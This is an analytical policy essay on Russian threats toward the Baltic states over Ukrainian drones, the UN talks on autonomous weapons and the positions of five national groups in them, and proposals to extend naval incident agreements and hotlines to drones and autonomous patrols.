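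Russia doesn't accept that it is the aggressor. It cited Article 51 to justify the invasion in 2022, although 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore the invasion as aggression. Shoigu's argument would make sense if Ukraine were the aggressor. For most lawyers, the rule that an aggressor can't claim self-defence settles the matter, but it may not restrain a government that has told itself and its public since the war began that it is defending itself.

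A Russian strike would also have to be necessary. Russia can shoot at the drones over its own territory, and claimed to have shot down more than 40 in the Leningrad region on 27 November alone. Bombing a Latvian base would stop the attacks only if the drones flew from there, and Russia has published no evidence of this beyond the SVR's assertion.

A country that agreed to host Ukrainian drone crews could become a party to the war, and the crews' launch sites could then be lawful military targets under the rules on how wars are fought. Russia's decision to extend the war to that country would still be unlawful. Baltic governments therefore have a good reason to keep making clear that they do not consent, whatever they think of Ukraine's attacks.

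### Pretext, pressure or sincere belief?

ISW sees the SVR's claims as part of a sustained effort to "set conditions" for violating Baltic and Finnish airspace or for military operations against the Baltic states. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, said he feared "propaganda preparation for something insane" and recalled that Russia had claimed Ukrainian provocations before it invaded in 2022.

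Petric was more reassuring, writing for Janes on 7 April that Russia was very unlikely to escalate against the four countries within six months. The Kremlin's statements had been passive and defensive, unlike the talk on state television. Russia seemed to be concentrating on protecting its own sites, for instance by letting private guards at energy facilities use military weapons. High oil prices were also offsetting some of its losses from when the ports stopped loading.

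Petric wrote before Shoigu's statement, so part of the reasoning soon went out of date. The forecast still held, as the six months ended in early October without a Russian attack on any of the four countries. It deserves only a little credit, because always predicting that Russia won't attack a NATO member would have produced the same record. Petric also said that the risk would rise if a Ukrainian drone attack killed large numbers of civilians.

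The threats are weaker evidence of a planned attack than they sound, because Russia has other reasons to make them. Estonian and Lithuanian ministers told Reuters that they read such statements as a sign of weakness, and Tsahkna thought Russia wanted to press Ukraine to stop its strikes. A Baltic security official thought the threats were mainly for Russian audiences, to hide how badly Russia was coping with the drones. In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 2 per cent estimate that Russia is planning an attack this year. If Russia would make such threats nine times in ten when planning an attack, and six times in ten when it only wanted to apply pressure, hearing them should raise the estimate to about 3 per cent. The estimate barely changes because Russia would probably make the threats in either case. Before its 2022 invasion, Russia had also gathered well over 100,000 troops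 around Ukraine, and a similar build-up near the Baltic states would be much stronger evidence than another speech.

Russia's claim could also be both pressure and a pretext, since a government can prepare a legal argument before deciding whether to use it. If Russia did use the claim as a pretext, the escalation would be deliberate, and the disagreement about the law would be an excuse for it rather than its cause. The escalation would be inadvertent, of the kind that conflicting readings of the law can produce, only if Russian leaders really believed that Latvia was helping to attack them. Outsiders can't tell whether they believe this, but shooting down stray drones and publishing their flight paths should help in either case, by correcting a sincere mistake or discrediting a false claim.

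However, published tracks may not show who launched a drone. In August, Lithuanian intelligence warned that Russia might stage a provocation in the region with captured Ukrainian drones, which the Russian state outlet RT (2026) dismissed as scaremongering. In May, a Ukrainian apology was enough to settle the incident over Estonia. But if a Ukrainian-made drone killed people in Riga or Tallinn now, officials there would have to ask whether Ukraine had lost control of it, Russia had diverted it, or Russia had launched it.

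## National positions on autonomous weapons in the UN talks

If software did choose the Latvian oil tanks after jamming cut the drone off from its operator, the drone was an autonomous weapon by most definitions. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and five protocols that ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. The disagreements are mostly about how armed forces may fight rather than when a state may use force, so it isn't obvious that they would make a crisis worse.

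### The drafting and the November 2026 conference

In 2023 the member states asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. It had to work by consensus, which in practice gives every member state a veto.

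The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out on its own. It also called on them to make sure that they could deactivate the weapon in time or that it would disable itself.

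The report the group adopted in September 2026 was weaker than an earlier version. It no longer refers to ethical considerations, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch (2026), which wants a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on these changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

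Another change matters more for crises because it leaves the UN Charter's rules on the use of force outside the report. Human Rights Watch notes that the report now covers only the law on conduct in war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Even if states turned every element of the report into a treaty, they would still have no agreed answer to whether a drone flight is an armed attack.

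The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the talks that openly favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, its supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument whose legal status was left open. Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

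The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", but it is less than most members wanted. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

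The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India and Russia voted against it. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

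### Five positions compared

Most of the main governments restated their views at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, and the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of it. The table combines those statements with the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, and earlier papers that Russia and China submitted to the talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a treaty.

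| | What counts as an autonomous weapon? | What human control is necessary? | Is existing law enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the situation | Yes, though states should spell out how it applies |
| **Russia** | An uncrewed system, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator | Some control, in whatever form each state chooses | Yes |
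| **China** | A lethal system that nobody controls or can stop, that attacks indiscriminately, and that learns in ways its makers did not expect | Other autonomous weapons must stay under human control | No, because it would ban weapons that meet its definition |
| **India** | The description in the September 2026 report | Control and human judgement, as the report sets out | It wants more discussion first, and no stigma on new technology |
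| **Treaty-seeking group** | The same description, as a starting point | Control that people can really exercise, over predictable weapons | No |

China's definition is narrow because a weapon must have all of these features at once. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and whose behaviour they couldn't foresee, so China can support a ban with little effect on its own programmes. In 2022 it added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Russia's phrase "other than ordnance" could exclude loitering munitions from its definition, however much they decide by themselves. These drones are arguably ordnance because they destroy themselves on their targets.

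The September report contains the first description that all these states have accepted. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, calls the result a mixed success. The description covers weapons and other components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without the operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Without that condition, Sari argues, a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to one, and the set of components that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next.

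SIPRI notes that an earlier version of the description did not cover software that only recommends targets. If a person approves each recommendation, the weapon does not count as autonomous, even if automation bias leads that person to approve nearly everything. Two air defence systems could therefore behave almost identically in a crisis while only one counted as autonomous.

The American and Russian positions give each government the most discretion over human control. "Appropriate" judgement can mean approving every shot, or it can mean deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then operates on its own. Austria told the September meeting that people must always remain in control, which sounds stricter but also leaves open whether a decision at launch is enough.

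American policy may be changing. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, cites the Washington Post on a June 2026 memorandum in which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It also contains safeguards similar to some that American diplomats helped to remove from the UN report. The United States may therefore have objected in Geneva because it didn't want other governments to judge it by an international standard, rather than because it wanted unpredictable weapons. A weaker directive would make that explanation harder to believe.

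The five positions differ least on who is responsible for errors. In 2019 all CCW members endorsed the principle that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability can't pass to a machine, but they disagree about whether that principle is enough. The chair said in March that some states see accountability gaps in existing law, which Russia and the United States consider sufficient (Al-Monitor (2026)). *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* raises the same concern about drones. If software attacks the wrong building, the commander may have had no reason to expect it and the programmer may not have intended it, so a court might find nobody guilty of a crime.

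In a crisis, state responsibility usually matters more than individual guilt. A government whose drone strays would want to deny that it meant to attack, and it can do so while accepting that it owes compensation. Records showing how the weapon chose its target would support its apology and make its denial more convincing. Mexico regretted that the September report did not do more on this kind of traceability.

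### The disputed rules on conduct in war

Most of the argument is over three rules. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. *Proportionality*, in this body of law, requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. *Precautions* include checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the civilian harm would be excessive. The main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States, India and Turkey have not joined it, but distinction and proportionality bind them as customary law.

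A machine can most easily distinguish military objects from civilian ones when they are military by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role in promoting the law of war, gives tanks, warships and military radars as examples. A bus that soldiers are using temporarily is much harder to classify, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and banning those that target people. The ICRC doubts that a weapon aimed at people could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The September report does not include either limit.

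Proportionality depends on comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, and that comparison changes during a battle. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before an air raid and nearly worthless once the raid is over. Supporters of the American position reply that no law requires a person to make this comparison at the moment of impact. An artillery officer, they argue, also decides before the shell lands and only has to make a reasonable judgment about what will happen.

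That reply is strong for a shell that flies for 40 seconds and weaker for a drone that circles for hours. Suppose civilians arrive near a radar at random, once every ten hours on average, and stay there. The chance that someone has arrived since the last human check is about 1 per cent after six minutes and 18 per cent after two hours. A person's decision at launch can cover both flights, but only if they allowed for the longer wait. This is why the limits on duration and area in the December draft were useful.

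Article 36 of the protocol also requires its members to review whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews too, as a matter of policy. Governments seldom publish their reviews, and Article 36 doesn't require them to. The December draft only encouraged states to share their review practices, and allowed for military and commercial secrecy.

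Software makes these legal reviews harder because an update can change how a weapon behaves without changing how it looks. At the September meeting, France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons as an unresolved issue. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that nobody would have to share source code (UN transcript of the final session). A rival therefore has little way of knowing what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operator, or whether any lawyer has considered that behavior.

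### A radar destroyed after the link fails

Suppose the invented neighbours Arva and Belmar are on the second day of a limited clash, so the law on conduct in war already applies. Arva sends a loitering munition to search a box 20 km wide inside Belmar for one type of mobile military radar. An Arvan officer is supposed to approve the target over a video link. Belmar jams the link, and the munition's software then allows it to search alone for up to 30 minutes. It finds a radar of the right type and destroys it, killing three soldiers. Nobody in Arva had seen that radar or could have called off the attack.

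The chair of the UN talks recorded an understanding that a weapon may fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation. If they have chosen only a class of objects and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the description covers it, as it does Arva's munition. If the officer had identified that battery before launch, the munition might have fallen outside the description, but Belmar's investigators would have found the same wreckage.

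The five positions lead to different judgements:

- **The American position.** The munition was autonomous once it began to choose for itself. The strike was lawful if the commander could reasonably expect to find only enemy radars in the box and no excessive harm to civilians. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area has to stop or ask for instructions, but this one stayed within both. A Belmari government that thought this way would count the loss as an ordinary one.
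- **The Russian position.** The munition may not be an autonomous weapon at all, and its owner was free to decide how to control it. Belmar would have no separate complaint about the software.
- **The Chinese position.** The munition wasn't indiscriminate and didn't teach itself anything, so it falls outside the proposed ban. But for up to half an hour nobody could suspend it, so it doesn't clearly meet the standard for an acceptable weapon either. A government could plausibly condemn the strike or ignore it, depending on what it wanted from the crisis.
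- **The Indian position.** India accepts the description and the need for control, but it hasn't said how it would judge a lost link. Having used Harops against Pakistani radars in 2025, it would find it awkward to call this kind of weapon unlawful.
- **The treaty-seeking position.** A military radar is the type of target that even the ICRC would allow. The December draft would also accept a weapon that disables itself after a set time. The complaint would be that no person could exercise control when it mattered, and it would be much stronger if the software had no time limit.

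If Belmar concluded that the strike was unlawful, it could protest, demand an investigation and claim compensation. A breach of the rules on conduct in war doesn't create a new right of self-defence. But under the narrow doctrine of *belligerent reprisal*, a state may break a rule of the law of war to make its enemy obey the law again. The reprisal must be a last resort and proportionate, and it must stop when the enemy complies. Belmar might use the doctrine to justify removing human approval from its own munitions. This is the most direct way a dispute over autonomy could lead to more dangerous behaviour, although Belmar would need that justification only if it thought such weapons were unlawful.

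If the munition instead mistook an airport's civilian radar for a military one and killed three air-traffic controllers, the strike would be a serious error or a crime under all five positions. Belmar would probably respond more forcefully whichever position it held, so its likely response depends more on the target than on its legal theory.

### Could these differences escalate a crisis?

Austria warned the September meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. Woodhams and Borrie raised a similar concern about secret national rules for drones. With autonomous weapons, one government might see an attack without human approval as a new kind of warfare, while the other sees it as a technical setting.

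Some historical evidence supports this, such as the Serb leaders' alarm at NATO's cruise missiles in 1995. In April 2017, a nerve-gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. The United States had not attacked the Syrian government over conventional bombing that killed far more people. The kind of weapon, not just the number of dead, can evidently affect whether a government uses force.

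But nearly every state had banned chemical weapons by then, and Syria had joined the ban in 2013, so both governments knew what was prohibited. There is no comparable rule for autonomous weapons. The Serb case doesn't depend on a legal disagreement either, since the missiles were alarming but not unlawful.

Recent drone crises count against the claim that disagreements over autonomous weapons could drive escalation. No government seems to have justified force by arguing that the other side's drone was autonomous. In 2019, Iran and the United States argued about where a Global Hawk was and whether destroying it justified force. When India sent radar-hunting munitions into Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan objected to the attack on its territory, not to the munitions' autonomy. McClafferty found that the escalation in that crisis was mostly deliberate.

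One reason may be that the victims of a strike can't easily find out whether a person approved it. Belmar would know within minutes that it had lost a radar and three soldiers, but it might need to study the wreckage for weeks to learn that nobody had approved the strike. It would probably have to decide how to respond before then. A leader who wanted to retaliate could claim that a machine had chosen the target, but the deaths would already provide a reason.

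Researchers who worry about how autonomous weapons affect stability mostly focus on mechanisms other than disagreement over definitions. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that such weapons would make crises less stable, chiefly because opposing systems could interact too fast for people to intervene. That risk would be the same if both governments agreed on every definition.

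A treaty that only some states joined could make the disagreement more dangerous. Løvold thinks states that are serious about rules will now have to look outside the CCW. Russia and the United States would have no veto there, but they could also stay away. Singapore, which also wants binding rules, told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. Such a treaty might also create the mismatch that Austria fears. If Belmar had joined a ban on such weapons and Arva hadn't, Belmar's public would see the radar strike as a crime and Arva's would see it as routine, so only one side would recognise the line, in Schelling's terms. However, Belmar's own weapons would be easier to stop, which would make at least its side of the exchange safer.

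For now, states' legal positions probably affect crises more by shaping which weapons they build than through the offence caused by using those weapons. A government that thinks approval at launch is enough has no legal reason to make its munitions stop attacking when they lose contact. Suppose two states, Arva and Belmar, agree to cease fire at 5 p.m., as India and Pakistan did, and one of Arva's munitions loses its link at 4:45. It may lawfully destroy a Belmar radar at 4:50. If it destroys the radar at 5:10 instead, Belmar sees an attack ten minutes into the ceasefire, and Arva can't quickly prove that nobody ordered it. If the software makes munitions stop attacking 30 minutes after they lose contact, Arva can avoid this by recalling those it can still reach and delaying the ceasefire until the others have timed out. Without a limit, Arva can't promise that the attacks will stop before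 the munitions run out of fuel.

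## Agreements on military incidents and proposals to extend them to drones

A ceasefire is easier to keep if each side knows how the other's munitions behave after losing contact. The Geneva talks have produced no rule on this, but several proposals for drones copy the rules that rival navies have had since 1972 for encounters between crewed ships and aircraft. The naval rules bar captains and pilots from certain actions near the other side and give the two navies a way to complain to each other. They don't limit anyone's weapons or settle who may use force.

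### The Incidents at Sea agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes at an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Under it, ships must keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, and ships spying on others must not endanger them. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships or drop objects near them. A navy planning something dangerous on the high seas normally gives three to five days' notice, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists.

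The ban on mock attacks is quite specific. Standing orders in the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) forbid crews to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at Russian ships and aircraft, shine searchlights into a bridge or cockpit, or deliberately interfere with communications. But the agreement sets no minimum distances. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct, so the two sides can still disagree about whether a pass was too close.

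Captains announce their intentions with short codes from a shared table. "RT9 – 6" means that a ship will cross 600 metres astern of the other, and "PJ3" warns of a steering failure. The other captain answers with one code if he has understood and another if he hasn't. A captain whose steering breaks can therefore explain the swerve before anyone takes it for an attempt to ram.

After an incident, American crews send a quick report and then a detailed one within 15 working days, preferably with video that shows both vessels. Naval officers discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché and take it up again at an annual review. Under U.S. Navy orders, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, so officers can deal with a dangerous manoeuvre without putting their governments' prestige at stake.

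### Did it reduce incidents?

The agreement probably reduced incidents, though nobody can say by how much. Pedrozo repeats a retired admiral's claim that they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". However, according to Bogart's review *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler lists just over 300 incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, the total would have reached that level within eight years, so these counts must use different definitions.

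The drop also came at a time when relations were improving anyway. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first arms control treaties at the same summit. The periods when relations were bad are more informative:

- **1973.** Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.
- **1980.** Months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations in a single month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow, according to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.
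- **1983.** After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet Navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The United States complained through the agreement's channel and the harassment stopped, writes Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*.

An American delegate quoted by Winkler thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services. So the agreement lasted partly because the Soviet Navy had its own interest in keeping it.

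The agreement helped less when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were claiming innocent passage through the Soviet territorial sea, and the Soviet Union held that its rules didn't allow passage there. The two governments ended the dispute in 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. Rivals rarely remove a cause of confrontation by agreeing on how to interpret the law, and this question was much narrower than the meaning of "armed attack".

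### Agreements with China and the line over Syria

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the 1998 agreement appears to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

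Pedrozo opposed signing an agreement with China modeled on the Soviet one, mainly because China and the United States read the law of the sea in opposite ways. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted their fleets to move freely. China objects to military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States considers it lawful. Rules for passing each other safely are of limited use if one side thinks the other shouldn't be there. Pedrozo also notes that Chinese fishing boats and civilian government vessels did most of the harassing, and a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't bind them.

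In 2014 Pacific navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and the United States and China signed a memorandum that refers to it. The code mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the former submarine officer Thomas Shugart, argues that the code would need changes to cover fully autonomous aircraft and that uncrewed ships need new rules. Chinese warships have continued to approach American warships dangerously despite the memorandum.

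American and Russian officers also had a telephone line from 2015 to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Russian jets still dropped flares in front of American Reaper drones there in July 2023 and damaged at least one. Officers could use the line to tell each other where their aircraft were flying, but the Russian pilots already knew what they were approaching.

### What changes without a pilot

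The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as manned, so it doesn't cover drones. Governments could easily change the definition, but many of the rules assume there is a person in the cockpit.

A pilot can answer a radio call within seconds. The operator of a large drone can sometimes reply through a relay on the aircraft, but a one-way attack drone may have nobody who can answer. A listener can therefore infer very little from a drone's silence, whereas silence from a jet is a reason for suspicion. Even so, the officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft.

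The ban on mock attacks has a similar problem. Sailors can see a gun turn towards them and turn away again. But a loitering munition aims at a ship just by flying towards it, so the same flight could be an attack, a mock attack or the shortest route back.

Pilots also had a personal reason to obey the rules, because a collision could kill them. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and hit it, causing the drone to crash. Shugart doubts that an agreement would have prevented this, since nothing physically stops a state from breaking one. The Russian crew still took a risk, but there was no one aboard the drone whose danger might have made them hesitate.

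Drones could improve the annual reviews, though, because their flight logs record altitudes that people might misremember, as one of the *Vincennes* operators did. But it would be difficult to persuade an air force to hand over a log that might reveal how its software works.

### Rules for autonomous patrols

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would agree on how their autonomous aircraft and vessels behave near one another, share information about sending them to disputed areas, and consult when something went wrong. Where the risk is escalation through fast automated responses, the agreement would mostly help defenders classify what they detect, because a defender who knows how a patrol normally behaves can recognise one that is behaving strangely.

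Extending these agreements to drones is attractive mainly because outsiders can see whether a drone follows a rule even if they can't inspect its code. Shugart sorts possible rules on this basis. A rival can often check a drone's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons, but can't readily check whether the drone is flying itself, what it will do if somebody fires at it, or which state controls it. A rule that drones must stay 5 km from warships is therefore much easier to police than one requiring a person to approve each shot.

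States may still break a visible rule if they gain enough by doing so. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. The old rules for capturing merchant ships required a submarine to surface, where its target could sink it, and the rules collapsed. Horowitz repeated the proposal in 2026 and suggested building on the existing American–Chinese maritime talks. The proposal has had little detailed study. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on the idea at which one participant guessed that the day's discussion had exceeded all previous work on it.

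A state could also declare its own rules without waiting for an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if somebody fires on them first. They argue that the result could be stable if every state did this.

Such a rule would be stable only if nobody ever fired by mistake. The two patrols in the disputed strait, described earlier, both followed one and lost eight drones each after one misread turn. If software made such a mistake once in 10,000 encounters, patrols that met 50 times a day would start an exchange of fire about every 200 days.

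The safer version is the compromise described earlier, which automates defence against missiles but leaves retaliation to people, so the first loss doesn't automatically trigger a reply. A rival couldn't verify that the software worked this way, and a state in a fight might remove the restriction within minutes. But a state has a reason to adopt the compromise even if its rival doesn't, because it keeps its automated missile defence and gives up only automatic retaliation.

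Horowitz and Scharre also consider paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a system is. This seems to me the weakest of their ideas, because a drone can switch modes in flight, a state might gain by making its drones look more autonomous than they are, and even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do. Shugart's proposal, a signal that a drone's operator has lost control of it, looks more useful. It would help with both routes to escalation, by warning the defender and by supporting a later claim that the flight was an accident. However, an attacker could send the signal falsely, just as it could falsely claim a malfunction.

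### Exclusion zones and built-in pauses

Keeping automated patrols apart is the surest way to prevent a clash between them. Horowitz and Scharre suggest closing some areas to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and waters that two states both claim. The patrols would then not detect each other, so the sequence of automated responses would not start. Both governments would also understand what it meant for a system to enter a closed area, which would leave them one less thing to interpret differently.

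Governments are least likely to agree on drone-free zones where they are most needed, because keeping drones out of a disputed area can look like giving up a claim to it. The zones also give defenders little extra time to respond to fast drones. A jet-powered drone as fast as the one over Poland in November 2026 would cross a 20 km strip in just over three minutes. A state that respects the zone also loses its surveillance there, which helps a rival that secretly sends drones in.

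Where patrols do meet, a state could program a pause before any automated reply except defensive fire at incoming missiles, so that officers have time to phone each other. Like a requirement for human approval, the pause would keep a first loss from triggering an immediate automated reply, but it would work even if no officer were watching when the loss occurred. As the example of the strait showed, the pause helps only if someone uses the time to make contact.

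One side could cheat by continuing to shoot during the pause. In that example, a boat with eight missiles could fire them all in less than two minutes and destroy eight of the other side's ten drones. But the side that paused would lose no more drones than in the accidental exchange, when both boats replied automatically. That loss may be acceptable to avoid an accidental battle between uncrewed patrols, but not if the drones are protecting a crewed ship or if losing them would open the strait to an invasion. Neither side could check that the other's software contained a pause until it was needed.

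### Warning a neighbour about a stray drone

A government that loses control of a drone could warn the country it is heading for. One precedent is the 1989 agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which the United States and the Soviet Union modelled on their earlier naval agreement. According to the U.S. Navy, it covers unintended entry into the other side's territory and hazardous interference with command-and-control networks. Both problems have since become common with drones. But the agreement binds only American and Russian forces, so it doesn't apply when a Ukrainian drone crosses into Latvia.

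An early warning would help the defending state classify the drone. It would also help with legal disputes, because a claim of malfunction is more convincing if made before the crash than afterwards. The defending state could still shoot the drone down, and the warning wouldn't make the crossing lawful.

A country at war risks revealing its plans when it warns other states about its drones. If Ukraine told Latvia in advance about an attack on Ust-Luga, the warning might leak to Russia. Ukraine could wait until a drone lost contact, but by then its operators might not know where the drone was. A state could also send a drone deliberately and use a warning to pretend it was lost. Even so, Belarus warned Lithuania about possible drones in May and November 2026, so a hostile government may see reason to give warnings without a formal agreement.

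### Where the diplomacy stood in late 2026

No group of states has adopted an incidents agreement for armed drones. UNIDIR's 2018 study called for states to develop common understandings about these drones. In 2024 Portugal spoke for a core group of countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *Military Application of Emerging Technologies Outpacing Norms Against Misuse*. The group pointed to a sharp rise in the spread and use of armed drones, and to legal and ethical problems with responsibility when manufacturers build them from commercial parts. Such statements keep the subject under discussion but don't set out what a commander should do near another country's drone.

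Talks between the United States and China have moved faster, though they concern AI in general. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, explains what counts as an incident. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

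Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). No written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side had explained how it would work.

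Few leaders would let software launch a "major" operation. The more plausible danger is an uncrewed boat that fires at a drone, or an air-defence battery in automatic mode, and a government could easily say that neither is a major military action. The word "involved" is also vague enough to cover a person who approved a patrol hours earlier. An unwritten understanding could still be valuable if officials on both sides used it to write narrower orders, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

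### When a government prefers ambiguity

Sceptics argue that hotlines work only when both sides want to clear something up, and that a government that has sent drones and intends to deny it has no reason to discuss them. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani armies couldn't use their hotline to settle whether Pakistan's first drone attacks had happened, because Pakistan denied them.

Governments also cut contact when relations are worst. Shugart writes that China treats military links as a reward for good American behaviour. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia agreed only in February 2026 to restore a high-level military channel suspended since autumn 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Shugart thinks an agreement can even do harm if one side treats a violation as a reason to escalate.

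Shugart's example of the Chinese–Indian border supports both sides of the argument. The two countries had several agreements to reduce tension there, but their soldiers still fought deadly clashes in 2020. They fought with fists and clubs, probably because of a rule restricting firearms, and more people might have died without that rule. Such rules may not stop a government that wants a confrontation, but they can affect how violent it becomes.

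Griffiths also argues that even a government that provokes an incident on purpose usually wants to control what happens next, so it needs the other side to understand how far it means to go. If Russia did send drones into Poland deliberately in September 2025, a hotline would not have prevented the flight, but it might have been very useful to both governments if one of the drones had hit a crowded building.
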